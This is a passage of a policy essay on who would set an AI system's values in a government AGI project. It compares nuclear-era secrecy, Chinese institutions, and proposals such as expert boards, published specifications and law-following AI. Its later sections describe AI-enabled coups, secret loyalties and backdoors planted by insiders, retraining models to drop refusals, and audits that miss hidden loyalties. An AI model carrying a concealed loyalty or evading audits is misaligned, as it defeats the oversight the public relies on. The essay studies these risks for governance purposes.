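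When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was amazed to find that Attlee's government had hidden about £100 million of atomic spending from Parliament, and officials had to explain to him how they had done it. In a February 1952 debate described in Time's *Great Britain Tory Triumph*, he accused Labour of concealing "this vast operation and its finances" without even a vote on the principle. Attlee protested that he had kept Churchill informed. But that October, when Hughes asked how he would give Parliament more control over the money, Churchill said he was content to follow the previous government's precedent. In the same exchange, a Conservative pointed out that the Ministry of Supply's current budget included exactly £100 million and that any member could have looked it up (Hansard, 1952). In 1956 another Conservative minister refused to disclose what nuclear weapons had cost (Hansard,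 1956).

Later governments consulted more people, but usually late in the process. Churchill's defense committee authorized a hydrogen bomb in June 1954. When the full cabinet discussed it three weeks later, some ministers complained that nobody had consulted them, and the meeting broke up in disarray. The cabinet approved the weapon at the end of July, and the public learned of it in February 1955. Parliament voted in 2007 on replacing Britain's nuclear submarines, three months after Prime Minister Tony Blair had exchanged letters about the plan with President George W. Bush. But authority to use the weapons stayed with one person. When Britain put missiles on submarines in the 1960s, the government ruled that no commander could fire them without the prime minister's specific authority.

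Excluding the legislature was therefore not unique to America or to wartime. The British case is not fully independent of the American one, because British officials and scientists had worked on the American project and brought its habits home. But under Britain's constitution ministers needed Parliament's support to stay in office, so they had more reason to inform it than American officials had to inform Congress, and they still told it almost nothing.

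### Who would decide in a Chinese project

China has not announced a national AGI project, so any account of who would run one is partly guesswork, but the Communist Party's overall authority is well documented. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that ministries write most of the country's AI rules, but the Party holds real political power and directs the ministries through its own commissions and committees.

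The obvious candidate to oversee a project is the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which took its present form in 2023. Its chair is Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body. According to MacroPolo's (2024) analysis of the 2023 reforms, the commission can make decisions as well as coordinate, and the Ministry of Science and Technology now serves as its office. *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (Goodrich, 2024) reports that the commission has approved new state laboratories and at least one national megaproject, for exploring and mining deep underground. A national AGI project would fit this pattern of approvals.

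That the commission would get the job is only an inference. Goodrich found almost no public references linking it to AI, although he thought it was almost certainly involved privately. Its full membership and any role it has in military research are secret. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026) reports a speech Ding gave on AI self-reliance in April 2026, but the speech doesn't establish that his commission runs any AI work.

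The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, is another candidate. After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the government. They never announced this role, and Sheehan could not confirm how it works. A military project would presumably answer to the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces. Xi Jinping chairs that commission and leads the Party, so he could probably settle any dispute among these bodies. The National People's Congress in practice approves what the leadership puts before it, and nothing suggests it would have a separate say.

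China already has a rule on AI systems' values. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which seven agencies issued in 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The Party officially lists 12 of these, including patriotism, harmony, and democracy and freedom as the Party interprets them. The measures also ban content that incites people to subvert state power. The main enforcer is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which makes companies register their models and have them tested before release. It is also the office of a Party commission that Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. According to Sheehan, the rules aimed to keep AI from weakening existing controls on online content. Companies still train the models, but the state dictates some of what the models must refuse, which no American agency does for models sold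 to the public.

The 2023 rule would not determine what a Chinese AGI obeyed. It exempts organizations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public, so a system for officials alone could fall outside it. It restricts what a chatbot may tell citizens and has no provision on refusing an unlawful order from an official. A project's managers might well train the system to be loyal to the Party leadership, but that is an inference from how the Party treats its army and its press.

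Chinese President Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control when he visited the White House on September 24, 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In its account of the talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), China proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. They also agreed to set up a safety channel. Xi repeated his call for human control in Shenzhen on November 19, while Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

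The concern seems to be more than diplomatic, since Chinese standards bodies listed loss of human control among the extreme risks of AI in a framework published in 2025. But "human control" only means that people decide rather than machines, and doesn't specify which people. A system that obeyed every order from Xi would be under human control, as would one that obeyed every order from Trump.

### How AI differs from the bomb

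*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear weapons. It concludes that an analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ a great deal, though it acknowledges that critics often reject such lessons because of those differences.

Private companies developed AI, largely in public view. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that the leading developers, the intellectual property and the investment are all private, and considers it too late for governments to monopolize the technology. The wartime government had no such owners to deal with, since it paid for the plants and gave contractors their orders. An opinion column in the South China Morning Post argues that the American state has gone from owner of the Manhattan Project to "tenant" in the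 Genesis Mission. Private owners can refuse terms, sue and talk to reporters, as Anthropic has done, but a state takeover would remove those options. Private owners have also published specifications, so members of Congress can already read the kind of document they would need to ask for, and could still do so after a takeover.

Nobody outside the Manhattan Project could examine a bomb in 1945, but more than a billion people use AI. If a company trained its public model to stop refusing some kind of request, users would probably notice within days. But this protection depends on officials and the public using the same model, and the Pentagon already had its own versions of Claude. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect changes to a model that only cleared staff can use.

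The postwar civilian commission had physical control of atomic weapons because it held the finished bombs and the plutonium and enriched uranium needed to make more. Custody of model weights would give a civilian board much less control, because weights can be copied. Anyone with a copy and enough skill could retrain the model to drop its refusals, even while the board held the unchanged original. The large data centers needed to run many copies of an advanced model are easier to guard and count, so control of computing power may be the nearest equivalent to control of plutonium. The risk of copying also gives officials a good reason for strict secrecy, which would keep out overseers too.

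The bomb also required far fewer decisions than an AI system would. Lawfare describes the Manhattan Project as a military-led effort with a single use. Its leaders had to decide whether to build the weapon, what to attack, when to attack and when to stop. An AI system gets millions of different requests, and each new version requires new decisions about how to handle them. No president could make all those decisions personally, so staff would make most of them while writing examples and scoring answers, much as Groves filled in whatever his superiors left open. Because the decisions recur, outsiders have more chances to intervene. Bard's dissent could not change the decision once the bombs had fallen on Japan, but a legislator who objects to an AI system's specification can try to change the next version.

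Finally, a bomb cannot refuse an order, so in 1945 any restraint had to come from people, such as Stimson when he struck Kyoto from the target list. The United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks in the 1960s, but the locks stop only people who lack authority, not a president who has it. An AI system that checked only whether an order really came from the president would have the same limit. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of an AI system that also checked whether the order was lawful, and their history offers no guidance on who should write that second check.

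### Gibbons's critique and the case for the analogy

Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Officials use them constantly, as when Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She thinks writers have given too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project label itself. The label encourages haste, but she wants the government to have time to deal with the threats that advanced AI poses.

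She compares the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons with the power of company heads such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to release a model. In both cases, one person makes a decision that could harm millions. But a nuclear launch kills directly within about half an hour, while a released model does harm later, through users the company head has never met. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent of a public release. She accepts the analogy mainly as a warning against leaving such decisions to one person.

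Her distinction is sound for commercial AI but weaker for a government project that keeps its best model for officials. The more closed such a project is, the more it would resemble the bomb. It might never release the model to the public, so the main danger would be what officials ordered the model to do, and responsibility for that would run up a chain of command to the president.

Defenders of the analogy can also argue that classification and urgency could restore the wartime pattern of secrecy, even though everyone would know that a national AGI project existed. Classification would limit who could read the specification, and urgency would give officials a reason to put off outside review. After May 1948, Britain's Parliament knew about the bomb but learned almost nothing more for years. A large, visible budget would not necessarily give legislators control over the project. Lawfare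 puts the Manhattan Project's yearly cost at about 0.4 percent of the US economy, equivalent to roughly $100 billion today, and nobody could hide that much spending on AI. But Britain's £100 million was in the published budget, and members of Parliament still had no control over what it paid for.

Some supporters of a national project think they can avoid this. Leader (2023), in *Charting a New Course*, proposes a National AGI Development Agency with the Manhattan Project's central command but without its secrecy, under an act of Congress that would set ethical and safety standards. He says the agency would have to balance openness against "the need for confidentiality", but doesn't say who would decide. If the agency's own managers did, they would be under pressure to keep more secret each time a rival caught up. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy and the race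 with Germany suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent. That is a little overstated, since the Franck Report reached Stimson, though the public did not read it before Hiroshima.

The defenders are right about access, but their argument about Congress's ignorance is less convincing. In 1944 Senator Thomas had never heard the word "fission" and could not have asked a useful question about the bomb. A senator in 2027 can ask for the specification by name, compare it with the ones companies have published, and get advice from thousands of experts who have never worked for the government. Officials could refuse to hand it over, but they would have to do so openly, and Congress could withhold funding in response.

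The parts of the atomic precedent most likely to carry over are therefore those that didn't depend on keeping the bomb's existence secret. Legislatures in both countries paid for a weapon without deciding how anyone would use it. Leaders chose whom to consult and left out people who might object. Subordinates made the decisions that nobody else had claimed, and the secrecy outlasted the emergency that had justified it. All of this could happen in an AGI project whose name and budget were public.

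The total surprise of August 1945 does not carry over to AI. Neither does the finality of the bombings, because people can retrain a model. The precedent is least useful for judging whether an AI system would refuse an order, because that would depend on what someone had decided while training it.

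## Should governments rather than companies set the values?

Unelected company executives now decide what the most capable AI systems will refuse to do. Supporters of a government project think elected officials should have that power instead. Critics answer that a state that controlled such a system would be harder to resist than any company.

### The argument from democratic control of force

The main argument for government is that AGI, and superintelligence even more so, will bring military power, which democracies put under elected officials. The institutions that restrain those officials have lasted for centuries, whereas the boards that restrain AI companies are new and have done badly. On this view, elected government should have the final say over these systems, including what they serve and what they refuse to do.

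Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for government control in Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence to make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear weapons. He considers it radical to let private executives hold that kind of power. He calls his argument for relying on established institutions Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who distrusted untried political designs. He writes that the US military could already seize power, and that Americans rely on laws, courts and shared norms to prevent this rather than giving companies their own nuclear arsenals. The special governance structures of AI companies, he says, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He probably means November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days because nearly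 all the staff threatened to leave.

AGI would clearly have military uses, since the Pentagon already uses commercial models in operations. But this supports government control only over those uses. A system that plans air strikes may also tutor children and summarize the news, and civilian command of the armed forces has never given a president control over what a tutor says. Aschenbrenner partly accepts this, since he would reserve military uses for the government and expects companies to develop civilian ones once the worst danger has passed. But if the military and civilian versions come from the same training, whoever sets the values of one will also set most of the other's.

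The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic brought the argument into public debate. Angelo (2026) reports in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* that Luckey, who founded the defense company Anduril, would give power over AI to the government. Luckey's best point is that even a contract term forbidding the targeting of innocent civilians leaves someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and a vendor that shares in that decision is making military policy.

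In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin concedes that this might be a reason to end the contract, but he thinks Luckey conflates two ideas. In his view, democracy requires that voters choose their leaders and that those leaders decide on national security, but not that private citizens supply whatever the leaders demand or face ruin. He considers such coercion typical of undemocratic states. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) likewise treats the dispute as ordinary bargaining until Hegseth went beyond canceling the contract.

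Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company limits on military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll weakens any claim that Hegseth was carrying out the public's wishes, though it doesn't give Anthropic any authority. Wiblin's distinction supports a company's right to refuse a sale, but leaves open whether the company should control a system powerful enough to affect everyone else.

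Sam Altman sided with the government in principle. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* quotes him as saying "we have to trust in the democratic process". But Semafor reports that he pledged not to conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he believes it violates the Constitution. With that pledge Altman, much like Anthropic, set a limit that elected lawmakers might want to remove.

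Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that if AI is comparable to nuclear weapons, as Anthropic's chief executive has suggested, then a company that builds it is creating a rival to the US military, and no government will tolerate that. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* reports that he also argued that Americans elected their government but not Anthropic. The blogger John Gruber (2026) reads Thompson's column as a case against rule by corporations, and quotes the journalist Nilay Patel, who reads the same passage as a case for fascism.

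Wiblin objects that Thompson moves from predicting what a powerful state will do to excusing it. Gruber objects instead that Congress was absent from the affair. Voters elect Congress too, so a demand from the Pentagon isn't the same as a decision by elected government.

### The argument from public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders reaches a similar conclusion in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, but his argument doesn't rest on military power. He argues that the public should share in the wealth from AI because companies built it out of humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. His model is Alaska, which has paid residents a dividend from its oil revenues for decades. He also argues that AI will change everyone's life, and that a handful of billionaires shouldn't decide how with almost no democratic input. Jacobin's *Everybody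 Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for more than half ownership, and adds that executives who predict devastation for workers can hardly call partial nationalization unfair.

The point about shared knowledge supports a claim to money better than a claim to set values. A songwriter whose lyrics went into the training data may deserve payment, but that alone wouldn't entitle her to decide which orders the system refuses. The point about changed lives is relevant to values, because people have an interest in how a system treats them whether or not they receive a dividend. But both points also apply outside the United States. Writers in India and Nigeria contributed text, and AGI will affect them too, yet Sanders's fund would pay Americans and answer to American institutions.

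The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) objects in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a US national project would exclude the roughly 95.8 percent of the world's population who are not American. He prefers AI companies whose shares people and governments anywhere can buy. To compare the two, he uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. He estimates that stock ownership around the world scores between 0.90 and 0.92.

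That is a small gap, and it comes from treating shares as votes. Shareholders' influence grows with their wealth, whereas rich and poor Americans have equal votes. Someone in a poor country with no savings would have almost no say under either plan. Still, Bostrom's figures undermine the assumption that national ownership is automatically more representative. The figures also favor the national project, because they are based on the assumption that every American would have equal influence over it.

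### One project or several

Many plans for government control would merge the leading companies' work into one project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare how one project and several would affect racing, security and concentration of power.

Merging the Western companies into one project would end the race among them, which gives each a reason to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson think the gain might be modest. Regulation could slow the companies without a merger, and teams inside one project could still compete. Rivalry also does some good, because it gives companies a reason to scrutinize each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

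A government-run project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might build a longer lead and use some of it to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own efforts or trying to delay the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A larger bureaucracy might also waste the advantage. And if the government had justified the project by the need to beat China, pausing would be politically harder, even with a comfortable lead.

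Government seems most necessary for security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that companies may be unable to keep well-resourced states from stealing model weights without government help. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is enough to require a government project. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and would get the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack it harder and sooner. Forethought concludes that merging projects into one is more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China. RAND's finding supports government help, but the government could provide or require strong security at several companies without controlling them.

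The comparison is less balanced on power, where it favors separate companies. A merger would remove rivals with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also remove the pressure to sell the best models widely, leaving everyone outside the project with weaker tools. And it would tie the project closely to the government, partly because a president can pay closer attention to one project than to five. The project's founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but Hadshar and Davidson consider these less robust than competition. A project with no rivals can abandon a policy without losing customers to a competitor, as a company would if it stopped selling good products.

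They call the overall question very unclear, but their best guess is that one project would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Their guess depends partly on putting the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than many researchers put it. Someone who thought that catastrophe much more likely, and who expected one project to be more careful, could accept their analysis and still favor a single project.

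The Anthropic dispute complicates the case for having several projects, because Hegseth could turn to OpenAI instead. Competition makes it harder for any one company to abuse its position, but it protects less against demands from a customer that every company wants to keep. Still, only a company separate from the government could have taken the dispute to court.

### Coups without cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains the most extreme danger. People who seize or abuse power have always needed soldiers to fire, police to make arrests and officials to process orders. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Commanders of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

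If obedient AI did the work of soldiers, police and officials, whoever commanded it would no longer need to persuade those people to cooperate. Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways AI could help a small group take power. A head of state could have military AI systems trained to obey the head of state personally, and might present this as ordinary respect for the chain of command. Insiders could train a secret loyalty into systems that the government then adopts. Or a few people could keep for themselves AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

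All of this could happen without anyone plotting it. An army might replace some of its drone operators with AI to save lives and money, then replace most of them. Each step could be reasonable by itself, but fewer people would be able to refuse an order.

A secret loyalty would be hardest to find in a project with no rivals. Today, researchers at one company can test another company's public models, and they have a commercial reason to publish anything alarming they find. Staff who change employers bring their suspicions with them. A government agency could use one company's model to check another's. In a merged project, the same organization would build the system and the tools for inspecting it. If AI did much of that work, a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the inspection tools and to its own successors. The military might run everything on that one model, in which case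 the loyalty would affect every unit.

Aschenbrenner would answer that companies are worse. He says they have so few internal controls that an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed. A government project would vet and monitor its staff, which should help against a lone engineer but less against the project's director, who would supervise the people doing the monitoring. A president might not need secrecy, because a specification that put the president's orders first would look like normal military discipline.

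### Thierer's objection and Cotra's warning

In an essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer opposes government control for reasons that don't depend on the risk of a coup. He expects officials to favor well-connected companies and protect them from new competitors. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set airline routes and fares. In the late 1970s President Carter chose the economist Alfred Kahn to fix the board, but Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured it so completely that it had to be abolished.

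Thierer argues that once the government has a stake in AI companies, decisions about how to design a model and what it may say become political. The Trump administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer also points to Federal Communications Commission chairman Brendan Carr, who threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' remarks about Trump. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, also warned against nationalization.

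The broadcasting example partly weakens Thierer's argument. Carr's agency owns no share of the broadcasters he threatened, and the Pentagon owned no share of Anthropic. If officials can pressure private companies through licenses and contracts, private ownership protects speech less than Thierer suggests. It still offers some protection, because a private company can go to court and a reader who distrusts one company's model can use another's.

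Thierer also assumes that competition will last. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes how it might end. The leading companies are now within a few months of each other. If AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, the leader's systems could improve so much in those months that they become vastly more capable than its rivals' systems. Other companies' AI might then be useless as a defense, leaving police and armed forces dependent on the leader's AI for protection, even against that same AI.

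Cotra writes that if the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be run by foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Her argument depends on how fast AI improves once it automates its own research. If progress were slower, rivals would have time to catch up, and the competition Thierer values would survive.

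Supporters of nationalization can use Cotra's argument against Thierer, since a market offers no protection once one company has outgrown it. Thierer could reply that a state that took over such a company would have its overwhelming AI as well as an army, police and prisons. Bostrom's related argument for keeping companies and governments separate is that each can veto the other if both have real power. Cotra, who doesn't ask for nationalization, wants companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders to verify it.

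A reader posting as Linch replied to Cotra that her scenario was much less likely than nationalization, in which the executive branch would control many details of what advanced systems value. Events in 2026 have so far fit Linch's view better, since Anthropic complied when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. But no company at that point had the kind of lead Cotra describes, and a company with such a lead might not have to comply.

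### From elected to legitimate

Even if a government is less dangerous than a company, it needs a legitimate basis for choosing values that people must live with. Supporters usually point to elections, which give officials an authority that no chief executive has, but that authority has limits. Wiblin gives the example of a fire chief who may lawfully close streets for public safety, but who starts demanding bribes to let people through. Someone who supported giving the chief that power can still object to how he uses it.

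A mandate won on other issues is a weak basis for choosing an AI system's values. Prices and immigration dominated the 2024 US presidential election, and neither candidate asked voters whom a superintelligent system should obey. Defenders of government can reply that voters never approve each decision. They elect people to handle unforeseen events, such as a pandemic or an attack, and judge the results at the next election. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion.

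That reply works well when the next government can reverse the decision. For choices meant to last, democracies often require more than winning one election. An amendment to the US Constitution, for example, normally needs two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Engineers could reverse a new specification by retraining the model, but the president's opponents could order that only if they could still win power, and a president with an obedient AI system might prevent them from winning it.

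Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a case where progress is so fast that the first project to build AGI determines what happens next in the world. The project might hand power back, for instance by giving the model weights to political leaders, but only if it chose to. A president elected for four years would then be deciding for people who had never voted on the question and might never get to. That is a reason for whoever controls the first system to leave lasting choices open until far more people can take part. The objection doesn't favor companies, since a chief executive in that position would have no mandate at all.

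Secrecy weakens the claim further, because voters can't judge a decision they don't know about. In November 1944, Americans reelected Roosevelt without knowing that he was building an atomic bomb. Voters could take the bomb into account when Truman ran in 1948, but by then he had been making decisions about it for more than three years. A classified specification would put voters in the same position. Supporters of a secret project can answer that elected members of Congress would oversee it for the public, but under current law officials wouldn't have to show those members the specification.

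The security argument doesn't justify that much secrecy. A thief could use the model weights, so any project would have to guard them closely. But a foreign spy would gain little from learning whether the system must refuse an unlawful order from the president. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish their general rules on whose instructions take priority. If the government took over their models and classified those rules, Americans would know less about the values their elected officials chose than they now know about the values company executives choose.

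## Which designs would keep one office from setting the values alone?

If the government published its system's rules, Americans could see what the system had to refuse, but the president could still change those rules without anyone's consent. Several writers have proposed requiring consent from others, such as technical experts, judges or foreign governments. This requirement would matter most if a president ordered staff to delete the rule that the system must refuse unlawful orders.

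### A board of experts

Hastings-Woodhouse would fill her board with civilians who understand the dangers of advanced AI. Her model for appointing them is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five people, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. The Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, but the AGI board's votes would be binding. She wants to avoid repeating 1945, when four physicists advised the Interim Committee but had no vote on it.

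The project would need the board's approval before and after a model's main training run, before staff used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, the technical staff would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. A simple majority would be enough for less risky, easily reversed decisions, such as approving a new test. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the size of the supermajority, but on a five-member board either two-thirds or three-quarters would mean four votes.

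Stopping the project would be much easier than continuing it. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The board would have the final say on resuming. The president could also order an immediate halt, but could not order the project past a checkpoint.

One weakness is that there is no agreement on who counts as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and those who knew the concepts were more worried. A president could therefore make the board more or less cautious by choosing which well-qualified people sit on it. Its members would also have to work with poor evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and she concludes that pauses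 are likely. Each pause would put the board under pressure to let work resume.

The board would not settle who sets the system's values, because Hastings-Woodhouse limits it, as far as possible, to technical safety. She leaves decisions about using AI for strategic purposes to the wider policy establishment and a geopolitics division inside the project, partly to keep the board from becoming too powerful. She concedes that the line between safety and strategy isn't sharp.

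If the president removed the refusal rule, the project's director could tell the board that the new model was easier to control than the old one because it did whatever its operators asked. On a narrow view of technical safety, that would be a reason to approve the model. If staff only edited the model's standing instructions, the change might not reach a checkpoint. Congress could give the board power over the specification as well, and require that some members be constitutional lawyers.

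### A commission and a published specification

Congress could instead copy its 1946 arrangement for atomic energy. Five full-time commissioners would run the project and would have to keep a joint committee of 18 members of Congress informed. The commissioners would approve the specification as part of their ordinary work, and three of them could change it. The joint committee would have no vote, but it could hire its own experts to explain changes, so it would not depend on the project's staff. Its members might not favor restraint, since the original joint committee pushed for the hydrogen bomb.

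The Senate could also confirm the project's director and perhaps the head of the team that trains the model. But when either of them leaves, the general law on vacancies usually lets a president fill the post with an acting official for 210 days without a Senate vote, which is long enough to retrain a model many times.

A special inspector general could check whether the project followed its own rules. Congress has created such offices for single programs, including the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank rescue of 2008. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends considering one for AGI because ordinary inspectors general are unlikely to have the technical knowledge. She wants it to examine how the project manages risk, but Congress could also have it compare the specification with the training examples and standing instructions. Inspectors general can demand records, take complaints from whistleblowers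 and report to Congress, but they cannot block a decision, and presidents have dismissed them.

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a channel for dissent, based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. In the AGI project, a representative could argue the employee's case to keep the employee anonymous. An engineer ordered to delete the refusal rule could use such a channel if it covered legal objections as well as technical ones.

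All these people could do more if the specification were public and officials could change it only by a recorded procedure. Congress could require the project to publish the text of each proposed change, the reasons for it and the names of those who approved it, then wait perhaps 30 days before training a model on the new text. The wait would give members of Congress time to pass a law stopping the change, and opponents time to organize. Because stopping the change would still take a new law, this would not be a veto of the kind the Supreme Court struck down in 1983.

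Publishing the system's rules is most useful against open favoritism. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty that a developer writes into its model specification. A rule that the system must obey the president personally would cause an outcry if it were published. The project could avoid that by putting the rule in a classified annex or in standing instructions, so the law would have to cover those too. The law could also require a digital fingerprint of every approved version of the model, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors could then check that the model in use was the one the commissioners had approved.

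### AI that refuses illegal orders

The designs above add people who can object to a change. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would also build a limit into the AI itself. They want Congress to require that AI agents in sensitive government jobs refuse illegal orders and refuse to carry out legal ones by illegal means. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

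One example is a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a "person" under that law and the state may be immune. Punishment would also deter the agent much less than it deters an official who fears prison or a lawsuit, so preventing the act becomes more important.

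More than 40 scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge, England, in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies' AI agents, but few disputed that lawsuits would restrain government AI agents less than they restrain government employees. The *Proceedings* also explain that law might be a better source of limits than a list of moral values because elected legislatures made much of it, it is written down in a few recognized places, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. This partly answers the objection that a small group of specification writers has no mandate to bind elected officials, because the writers would be applying rules that legislators had already passed.

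O'Keefe and colleagues would not require the system to refuse everything that might break a law. They care far more about preventing murder and violations of the Constitution than jaywalking, and they accept that an agent should sometimes act when the law is unclear. Someone therefore has to decide what the law requires, and they consider several options for who that should be.

A system that relied on its own reading of the law might reach a strange conclusion and act on it in thousands of cases at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the system predict how a court would rule. The prediction could not factor in the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon, since none of those would make the act legal. But many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court, so the system would have few decisions to base a prediction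 on. It would have the fewest for secret programs, where a refusal might matter most.

Following the courts also creates a new concentration of power. If one district judge could change how every government system understood the law, people would put heavy pressure on that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases.

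O'Keefe and colleagues leave for further research whether a law requiring AI systems to reject some of the president's legal interpretations would intrude on presidential authority. The question is central to a government-run AGI project because it bears on whether the president could overrule the system. A system that accepted the Justice Department's reading of the law would have assisted President George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance, while one that predicted the courts' view might have refused. Congress would need to specify that the courts' reading prevails, and the administration would probably challenge that law.

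Even a system that read the law perfectly would permit some abuses. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI takes them at much greater speed or scale. A police officer may lawfully watch people on a public street, but the legislatures that allowed this were not thinking of a system that could follow everyone in a city at once. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to a machine.

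The president could also order staff to train the refusals out. O'Keefe and colleagues offer two ways to make that harder. Congress could require the government to run AI agents only on chips that reject any agent without a certificate that it follows the law, and courts could cancel official directives that came from an uncertified agent. Both would make the certifying body very powerful, and if it were part of the executive branch, the president could probably dismiss its leaders.

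### Checking a model for secret loyalties

None of these rules would help if an insider trained the model to ignore them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe four kinds of defense. Developers can protect their training systems with strict access controls and logs that nobody can alter. They can also check the training data and record where it came from. Auditors can test the finished model's behavior and examine its weights for signs of tampering. Operators can monitor the model while it works and block harmful actions, in case the earlier checks missed something. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four significantly underdeveloped.

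How much an audit can find depends on what someone has hidden. Banerjee and Aarne think ordinary tests can catch a broad political bias fairly easily. A backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger, is harder to find. A secret loyalty that needed no trigger and that the model actively concealed would be the hardest. They thought models were not yet capable of this but might be soon.

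Researchers have begun to test audits on models with deliberately hidden behaviors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, including some with secret loyalties to particular countries. Direct questions don't reveal these behaviors, so researchers can use the models to compare detection methods. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that tests that examined only the models' responses rarely detected loyalty to a politician, even when auditors knew which politician to look for, but checks of the training data did find it.

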